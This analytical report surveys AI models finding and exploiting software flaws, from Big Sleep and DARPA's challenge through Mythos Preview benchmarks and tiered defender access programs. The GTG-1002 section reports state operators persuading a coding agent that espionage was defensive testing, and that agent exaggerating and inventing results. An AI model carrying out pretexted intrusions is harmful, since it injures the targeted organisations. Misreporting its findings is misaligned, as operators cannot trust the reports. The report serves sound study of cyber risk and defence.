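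The last step matters most because language models often describe flaws that don't exist, and a crash recorded by a debugger shows that the model didn't invent the bug.

Fuzzing had missed the flaw partly because Google's fuzzing service mistakenly tested SQLite without the component that contained it. But when the team ran a fuzzer for 150 CPU-hours on a version that included the component, it still found nothing. The faulty code also runs during harmless queries, so reaching it gives a fuzzer little sign that a crash is close. A model that has read the code can identify −1 as a special case and write a query that uses it.

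Finding one flaw didn't show that agents were better than fuzzers. The Big Sleep team called its results highly experimental and thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably do at least as well.

In July 2025 Google reported that its threat analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw in SQLite. The analysts couldn't identify the flaw, but Google's AI agent, Big Sleep, used their clues to find it in time for the developers to fix it. Google said it believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw. It published little of the evidence, so outsiders can't judge how close the attack was. The find also depended on good intelligence from the analysts, who had told the agent roughly where to look.

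### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs. Most were new flaws modelled on old ones, so that a language model couldn't recall the answer from its training. The systems had to find each flaw, prove it with an input that triggered it, and write a patch, again without human help.

DARPA (2024) reported the results of the semifinal, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reported the results of the final. The totals are for all teams combined.

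| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
| Real flaws patched | Not reported | 11 |

Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws and 12 patches in the final. The teams kept searching real software in exchange for bonus payments and had found 83 flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

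DARPA put the average cost in the final at about $152 per task and the average time to submit a patch at 45 minutes. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* explains that a successful task could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on somebody else's bug report, or a bundle of these, so one flaw could count several times and the $152 is not the cost of finding and fixing a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws they found. That figure overstates what a single team would have spent per flaw on computing, because the seven duplicated one another's work, but it leaves out two years of engineers' salaries.

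Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same 63 flaws under ideal conditions, and it found 34. The contestants found 22 of the 29 it missed. Triggering some of these required correctly structured PDF files or spreadsheets, and others sat behind compression or text encodings. The fuzzer found 75% of the flaws in C programs but only 17% of those in Java programs, where inputs tended to follow more complicated rules. In 15 of the 22 cases, though, the contestants had a recent change to examine, as Big Sleep did with SQLite, which made the task much easier than finding an old flaw somewhere in a million lines of code.

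The scores are also a weaker measure of the AI than they seem. Team Atlanta, a group of universities and Samsung Research, won with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up, largely because its system ran for the whole 143 hours while its closest rivals' systems stopped.

AI-written patches turned out to be harder to check than the flaws AI found. An input that crashes a program proves that something is wrong, but no equally simple test proves that a patch is correct. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents the flaws and the inputs that triggered them. Among the patches that passed every automatic test, human reviewers found that 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The two leading contestants did better, with about 80% of their patches correct, but two other teams got less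 than a third right.

### What one maintainer received

Daniel Stenberg leads cURL, a data-transfer tool that runs in phones, cars and medical devices. He estimates there may be 30 billion copies. Within about a year, he saw the worst of AI bug-hunting and then some of the best.

*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports a talk in which Stenberg described a submission from May 2025. The submission gave a detailed account of an exploit and included a record of a debugging session, but the function it named did not exist and the session was fake. Asking a chatbot for such a report takes almost no effort, while checking one can take a maintainer hours. Stenberg said that about one security report in six used to be real, but that this had fallen to one in 20 or 30. KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* gives his total for 2025 as 185 reports, of which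 fewer than 5% (nine at most) described real security problems.

In the same period, skilled people were sending Stenberg excellent AI-assisted reports. *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), a post on his blog, dates the first accurate one to August 2025, from the Big Sleep team. A month later the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, most of which he had found with an AI tool called ZeroPath. The project made about 50 fixes from that list, although it was already running fuzzers and several conventional code analysers continuously.

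Fuzzing could hardly have found some of these mistakes. For example, the tool found that cURL's code for Telnet, an old remote-login system, broke the rules of the Telnet protocol. Code can break a protocol without crashing, and a fuzzer that watches for crashes won't detect that. The tool could also check code for unusual systems that nobody had compiled for testing. Stenberg still called this "more evolution than revolution", since cURL normally fixes several hundred bugs per release.

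The worthless reports kept coming, and cURL stopped paying for security reports at the end of January 2026. Its bug bounty had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws since 2019, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (daniel.haxx.se).

The reports then improved. daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says that from March they arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities. That share was as high as before AI. Many of the other reports described ordinary bugs worth fixing. At that rate the project would confirm about 57 flaws a year, close to Stenberg's forecast of nearly 50.

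Better models are probably the main cause of the improvement, though ending the payments may have driven away some of the people who sent junk reports. But in early February Stenberg had said that stopping the payments seemed to make little difference, and people from more than 25 other projects told him they were seeing the same improvement. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, dates the change to the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The evidence is limited, because Stenberg's poll was informal and people who report flaws rarely tell him which tools they use.

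The better reports created more work. In a remark quoted by Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), Stenberg said he was spending hours a day on them. He finds that most of the time goes into agreeing as a team that a problem is real, and that writing the fix is usually quick after that. In terms of the head-start arithmetic, AI had sped up discovery but not triage.

Stenberg also began to receive detailed duplicate reports. Different people were evidently finding the same flaws with similar tools, which suggests faster rediscovery than the 2017 studies measured. He worried that attackers could use those tools too, and find flaws before overworked projects had fixed them.

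### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and said the model had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source software. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the model did this without special tools or prompts. If so, the ability came mostly from the model itself, not from an elaborate harness like those the DARPA teams had spent two years building.

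Some readers took the announcement for advertising. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (2026) objected that Anthropic had given details of only three of the flaws. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, answered the sceptics in a comment reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog, arguing that the work suits language models unusually well because flaws follow patterns, models can learn from many public examples, and they can test each guess immediately.

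The results for the web browser Firefox are better evidence, because its maker, Mozilla, checked them. Anthropic first asked the model to reproduce old Firefox flaws, and it did well. But it might have seen those flaws in training, so Anthropic then asked it to find new ones. The model reported its first new flaw after twenty minutes. By the time Anthropic's staff had confirmed and submitted it, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

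Over two weeks it found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Anthropic notes that those 14 equal almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic had submitted 112 reports in all, and Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) says the other 90 or so concerned crashes and logic errors that were not security problems. A crash is good evidence that a bug exists, but somebody still has to decide whether the bug is dangerous. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* says these reports differed from the usual AI submissions because each came with a minimal test case, which let engineers reproduce the problem quickly.

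Opus 4.6 was far worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Anthropic gave it the Firefox flaws and had it try several hundred times to write exploits, at a cost of about $4,000. It succeeded with two of the flaws, and those exploits worked only in a test version of the browser that lacked some normal protections, including the sandbox that limits what a hijacked page can do. Anthropic concluded that defenders had the advantage for the moment, but thought the gap between finding and exploiting flaws was unlikely to last very long.

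### GTG-1002: an attack run largely by AI

An attacker doesn't always need a new exploit. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it called GTG-1002, which it linked with high confidence to the Chinese state, had used the company's coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the operators told the model it was doing defensive security testing, then had it scout networks, exploit weaknesses, collect passwords and sort stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

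Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Independent analysts noted that the tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source, so what was new was the scale and coordination. The model also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its output by hand, much as Stenberg had to check the reports he received. Other security researchers complained that Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces they needed to verify the account or look for the same intruders elsewhere.

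The 80% to 90% figure comes from Anthropic and measures how much of the work the AI did, not how much it improved the results. A script that scans thousands of machines also does most of the work. Woodward and Rogoyski add that AI companies need to raise enormous sums and have a commercial reason to make their models sound formidable. Still, a company gains little by inventing a story in which spies misuse its product, and the modest results make the account more believable. Woodward and Rogoyski also say that the AI-run campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as missing patches and default passwords. If that holds, the early danger from AI attackers comes less from zero-days than from many more n-day attacks at once.

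In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported results that did not rely on Anthropic's claims. Over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. None finished the attack, and their activity was fairly easy to detect. These models did not include Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April.

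## Claude Mythos Preview and the size of its lead, April to June 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser.

That claim combines finding flaws with exploiting them, and the evidence of a large lead is much stronger for exploiting. Claude Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws but not at exploiting them, so its successor could be far ahead at exploiting them but only slightly ahead at finding them.

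### The flaws Anthropic showcased

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers searched for vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and told the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first scored each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain one. Separate copies of the model then each took a file, starting with the highest-scoring, and ran the program to test their guesses. A final copy judged whether each report was real and worth pursuing. The harness was simple, so most of the skill had to come from the model.

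The oldest flaw had gone unfixed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It was in how OpenBSD handles messages in which one computer tells another which pieces of data have arrived. OpenBSD checked the end of the reported range but not the start. An attacker could send a start so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and OpenBSD would treat one number as both too low and too high. It would then try to add to a list it had just emptied, and crash. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

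FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses, had a 16-year-old flaw much like the one Big Sleep found in SQLite. FFmpeg used the number 65,535 to mark positions that belonged to no part of the picture. An attacker could build a video frame with enough parts that one was numbered 65,535. Real video has only a few parts per frame, and years of fuzzing had missed the flaw. Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to exploit.

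The OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws are good evidence that the model could examine heavily checked code more thoroughly than people and fuzzers had. They are weak evidence of its ability to write exploits, since one flaw causes a crash and the other may be of little use to an attacker.

A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, is better evidence. Code in a file-sharing service copied up to 400 bytes into a space with room for 96, almost the same mistake as in the file-server example. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote an exploit without human help after the first request. The exploit gave anyone on the internet full control of the server without a login. It needed more than 1,000 bytes of data but could fit only 200 into one message, so the model spread it over six. The flaw was fairly easy to exploit because the standard protections happened not to cover this code. Opus 4.6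 had also exploited it, but only with human guidance.

Linux was harder to exploit because its kernel, the core of the operating system, loads at a random place in memory, so an attacker who can change memory doesn't know what they are changing. Mythos Preview got around this by chaining flaws. For example, it used one flaw to learn where the kernel was, a second to read an important record and a third to overwrite memory, which gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Anthropic had nearly a dozen such chains, but they all required an attacker who could already run programs on the computer. The model also found kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them.

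Outsiders could check few of these claims in April, because maintainers had fully patched less than 1% of the flaws. For some of the others, Anthropic published a hash, a short identifying code computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the document existed in April, but not that the flaw was serious.

Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of severe flaws is partly extrapolated from 198 reports that outside reviewers had checked. The reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic sends reviewers the most severe flaws first, so those 198 may not be typical of the rest.

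### From known flaws to working exploits

Anthropic repeated its Firefox experiment, in which Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181. Both tests ran without a full browser's protections.

Another of Anthropic's tests separates the two skills better. The company ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash in each run. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two mildest levels, more than twice as many as Opus 4.6, which caused roughly 250 to 275. At the most severe level, where the attacker controls what the program does next, Mythos Preview caused ten and Opus 4.6 caused none.

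Academic researchers published two harder tests in May. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. Each model received the vulnerable code and the patch, so it started with what an attacker can learn from patch diffing. V8's normal defences were on, including a sandbox around the memory that a web page uses.

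The test breaks exploitation into 16 steps, from running the faulty line of code to running any code the attacker chooses. A program checks each step using random values, so that a guess or an unsupported claim of success won't pass. Each model had three tries per flaw, with up to 300 actions per try. The table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each stage in at least one try.

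| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Got outside the sandbox | Ran code of its choice | Average cost per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |

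The models differ much less in triggering flaws than in exploiting them fully. GPT-5.5 did exploit one flaw to run its own code when it used OpenAI's harness instead of the standard one. Mythos Preview cost four times as much per try as GPT-5.5, but a bigger budget for the weaker models would probably not have closed the gap, because they often got stuck with many actions left.

Since these flaws were public, the model might have been repeating exploits from its training data, but one case counts against that. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview wrote a reliable exploit for a flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time. Lee and the developer of one of those public exploits had privately discussed the approach the model used, but dismissed it as too complex.

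*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of software, with 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and 161 other open-source projects. For each flaw, a model received an input that triggered it and had two hours to turn that input into an exploit that retrieved a secret from the target. Wang and colleagues ran the main test with standard defences off, then reran the successful cases with them on.

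| Model | Exploited the intended flaw | Retrieved the secret through any flaw | Succeeded again with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 is again very large, but its lead over GPT-5.5 is smaller than in ExploitBench. The lead over GPT-5.5 almost disappears if break-ins through a flaw other than the assigned one also count. GPT-5.5 also exploited more of the Linux kernel flaws than Mythos Preview did, 22 to 12. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials itself and, according to Wang and colleagues, adjusted the model's instructions, which may have improved its results.

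The two-hour limit, however, probably lowered Mythos Preview's exploit count. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, the model was still producing new exploits well after the second hour, while Opus 4.6 had stopped at about 15 within the first thirty minutes. They did not run the six-hour test on GPT-5.5.

Both benchmarks gave the models the flaw, but Cheng and colleagues also ran a small test in which the models had to find it first. The test used 12 attacks on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, all reported after the models' training data ended. In simulation, with eight tries at each case, Mythos Preview exploited flaws in all 12 and took $35 million, compared with $20 million for the next-best model.

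### A simulated attack on a company network

An exploit usually gets an intruder into one machine, but a serious attack continues from there. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test how well models can carry out these later steps. The attacker starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack into 32 steps across nine stages, including exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving between machines. AISI estimates the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

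In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had finished 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish any. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April version had failed it, though it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial equipment.

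AISI tested an earlier version of the model first, so the difference between these results is not evidence of a month of rapid improvement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that there were two versions all along, and that Anthropic's partners received the stronger one on 7 April. Ten attempts is also a small sample. If two equally good models finished nine of twenty attempts between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. The same caveat applies to Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 on this test.

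The simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked much of the security software that companies normally run, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Each attempt used up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and the model's performance was still improving at that limit.

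AISI also uses a set of shorter tasks to estimate the longest cyber task a model can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both clearly beat that trend, but AISI couldn't measure by how much, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt and the set had none hard enough to find its limit.

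### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to get around this problem in June by putting about fifteen cyber benchmarks on a single scale. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty together with each model's skill, so it can compare models that weren't all tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI also adjusted for benchmarks on which a perfect score is impossible. For example, ExploitGym's designers thought that only 60% to 70% of its flaws could be exploited, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score.

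It then compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months.

Seven months ahead of trend means that Mythos Preview reached in April a score that past progress would have produced around November. Competitors did not necessarily need seven months to catch up, because they could be ahead of the trend too. Both models date from spring 2026, so the central estimates put Mythos Preview about four months of ordinary progress ahead of GPT-5.5. The intervals overlap, so the true gap could have been much smaller or larger.

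The seven-month figure also depends on the tests described above. Much of the jump comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulations and Anthropic's smart-contract test. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials for all of these except AISI's simulations.

Most of the fifteen benchmarks measure exploitation. Epoch AI found no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 large organisations had published. It found a steep rise in April and May. But much of that rise could have come from more searching rather than better searching, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

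Daniel Stenberg's cURL project was a harder test because several AI tools had already searched its code. Mythos Preview reported five problems, one of which was a real, low-severity flaw. Stenberg saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. Other people were still reporting real flaws in cURL that spring, so there were more to find.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits. Epoch thought the main improvements in finding flaws were probably fewer false reports and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

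### Could small models have found the same flaws?

AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws, objected to Anthropic's account almost immediately. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, argued that the advantage lies in the system around the model and the expertise built into that system. He gave eight small, cheap models the faulty FreeBSD function, with some explanation of where its data came from, and asked whether it was secure. All eight found the flaw, including an open-weight model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

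The OpenBSD flaw was much harder for the eight models. Only one found the whole chain of mistakes, another found part of it, and one classified the code as robust. The models' rankings also changed completely from task to task, which is why Fort calls AI's cyber ability "jagged".

A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of the post, objected that Fort's test left out the hard part, which is finding the flaw within a large codebase. Mythos Preview had started with the whole codebase and no hint about which function was wrong. Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper limit on what these models would achieve unaided. He replies that a good harness narrows the search before the model examines the code closely, as Anthropic's harness did by ranking files.

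False alarms are a more serious problem for the small models. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD function three times each, and they wrongly called it vulnerable in 12 of 18 runs. In a codebase of 10,000 functions with one flaw, a model with that error rate would report the real flaw along with more than 6,600 false ones. Repaired code looks a lot like faulty code, so this is probably an unusually hard case. But even a 1% error rate would produce about 100 false reports in the same codebase that a person or program would have to check.

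Fort's company then tried the harder task of finding the FreeBSD flaw without anyone choosing the code in advance. According to AISLE's *System Over Model*, its scanner found the flaw repeatedly, even with the 3.6-billion-parameter model. In an outside test, described in *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, though a second run put that result in doubt. The 50 files came from the part of FreeBSD that contains the flaw, so this was still a much smaller search than Mythos Preview's, which covered hundreds of files. In both tests, the flaw was already known to be there.

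New discoveries avoid that problem. In *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three publicly recorded FreeBSD flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in one release cycle, after the showcased ones had been patched. The tally is small and comes from an interested party. Because AISLE uses many models, it also doesn't show what the smallest can do. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes how the security engineer Niels Provos reproduced Mythos-type findings with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a harness. Together with the cURL result, this makes it likely that a skilled team could already find many such flaws with models anyone could buy.

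The objection is much weaker for exploits. Fort told the small models that the FreeBSD exploit was too long to fit and asked them for a solution. None of their answers included Mythos Preview's solution, which was to split the exploit across several messages. Some gave plausible alternatives, but he didn't test whether they worked. He argues that this matters less for defenders, who need to find and fix flaws far more often than exploit them.

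But a working exploit also helps defenders decide which reports to deal with first. Carlini and colleagues say that from the source code alone, they might have assumed FreeBSD's standard protections made its flaw harmless, but the exploit proved that they didn't. For maintainers like Stenberg, such proof could save more work than a longer list of possible flaws.

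## Defender-first access: who was protected first, and why

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, so it had to decide which defenders could use it. OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai faced similar decisions about their own models. These choices determined whose software got searched for flaws first and who had to wait for other people's patches.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic named 11 launch partners, all American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic picked the participants itself, although it was already discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

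Anthropic offered members up to $100 million of free use of the model. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic expected members to share lessons with each other where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

About 150 more organisations joined the program on 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They came from more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, which the first group mostly lacked. The main criterion was how much harm an attack on an organisation's code could do. For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet security requirements, since an intruder in a member's network might be able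 to use the model too.

Few governments were involved. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access. A few Indian organisations also joined, but their names have not been made public, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026).

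In August, Anthropic began offering code scans by Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, to business customers on its Enterprise plan (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they have no direct access to the model and can't ask it to write an exploit. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build the model into their products in the same way. This is safer than direct access, but an attacker could still use a list of flaws. Anthropic intends the scans for code that the customer owns, and ownership may be hard to check when the code is open source.

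The US government gained influence over access during the year. Anthropic consulted it before expanding access in June, and at one point the government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards. By October, Anthropic was offering newer versions of both.

### The October tiers

Anthropic had also been running a Cyber Verification Program, which let vetted security professionals use its Opus and Sonnet models with fewer safeguards. On 6 October it merged this program with Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says all three tiers of the merged program include Mythos 5.1. The table gives the rules from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a guide for applicants.

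| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking flaws | Also authorised attacks on systems, and writing exploits | Also authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
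| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals must show government ID and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm, which breaks into clients' systems with their permission, needs evidence such as a recent credit for finding a flaw. For the two higher tiers, an organisation must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access. High demand has delayed Red Team reviews beyond the two-week target.

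Existing Glasswing members entered Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). So the organisations Anthropic chose first also got the loosest restrictions. A power company applying in October would normally get Defense Access, because running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access.

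Members must also accept monitoring. Anthropic keeps their data to look for misuse, and by default its staff can review activity that its automatic systems flag. It exempts organisations that already had permission to use its strongest models without data retention. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the program as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring to get rid of filters. The retained data could include details of a member's own unpatched flaws. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies store this data on cloud systems they control. It can also withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies, which in every tier forbid activities such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks.

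Anthropic tested the access tiers on ten multi-stage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. For users without membership, the safeguards stopped Claude Opus 5.5 at the first prompt in all 50 attempts. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 attempts, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34 (68%). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the model's success rate without safeguards as 67.6%, which is practically the same.

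Vetting and monitoring provide almost all of the Red Team tier's protection against this kind of attack. The Defense Access result is more reassuring, but the test covered whole operations. A dishonest member might get further by planning the attack themselves and asking for help only with steps that look like ordinary defence.

### OpenAI and Z.ai

OpenAI restricted access more by user than by organisation. According to Live in the Future, a website that compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security professionals, a broader group than Anthropic's Glasswing partners. The site counts 12 Glasswing partners, but that includes only the organisations named in the launch announcement, one of which is Anthropic itself.

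OpenAI also runs a defensive program called Daybreak. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* suggests that Daybreak probably contributed to the 2026 rise in published flaws.

OpenAI set tighter limits for GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. It plans to give more defenders access, with relaxed safeguards, through Daybreak. Like Anthropic's tiers, this separates access to the model from access to its most dangerous capabilities.

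Z.ai had less control because it intended to publish its model's weights. It had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, and it judged the model capable enough to justify delaying publication for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments during the delay. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It could monitor its partners then, but it acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were published.

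### Who had to wait

Access to Anthropic's Mythos models widened in five main steps.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations, mainly makers of critical software | Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more, including utilities and healthcare | Mythos Preview, once they met the security requirements |
| 21 August | Claude Enterprise customers | Results of Mythos 5 scans |
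| 6 October | Verified security teams, maintainers and individual researchers | Mythos 5.1, with blocks that depend on the tier |
| 8 October | Open-source projects that ask for it | Free scans by Anthropic's strongest models |

Smaller organisations mostly had to wait until October. NexPanamá's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of Anthropic's announcement, lists regional hospitals, municipal utilities and small security firms among those who could now apply. Interact Software, which makes internal websites for businesses, announced in *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that it had received Mythos 5.1. The announcement came on 28 October, 204 days after the launch of Project Glasswing.

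Some infrastructure operators lack the staff to use a model, so Anthropic began a separate program on 8 October that sends engineers to work with the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks (Anthropic, 2026). The company acknowledged that Project Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

The applicants' guide doesn't name any barred countries. But in its launch announcement, Anthropic lists China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks, and argues that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. It has named no Chinese or Russian firms as partners. Anthropic therefore very likely kept such firms out in practice. Most other countries were also outside the June group, which covered little more than 15 of the world's roughly 195. Deciding which countries get in also gives the United States diplomatic leverage.

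### The complaint and the reply

Organisations without access had to prepare for attackers with better models than their own. HaystackID, a company that publishes a newsletter on security and legal technology, complained that defenders outside Glasswing "inherit the threat model without the tool". *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy institute IAPS, described the program as limiting the model to a few major technology companies. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The program had roughly 200 members by then, at most about 0.2% of that number.

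Early access may also help members commercially. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and their smaller competitors had to wait for access. Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined as defenders but also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services.

Anthropic argues that fixing flaws in its partners' code reduces the risk for everyone who uses that code, billions of people by its estimate. This is a good reason to start with the makers of popular software. In the earlier file-server example, a hospital with access to the model might find the flaw but would still have to wait for the vendor's patch. Giving the vendor access could protect every customer, including those in countries with no members.

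But an outsider that is slow to install a patch may be worse off for a while, because attackers can study the patch. Patches also don't help with software that only one organisation uses, such as a city's own billing system, or with mistakes in how a hospital has set up its network. Nobody else is likely to search those systems for flaws on their owners' behalf. The argument therefore justifies giving vendors access first, but it is a weaker reason to keep other defenders waiting for six months.

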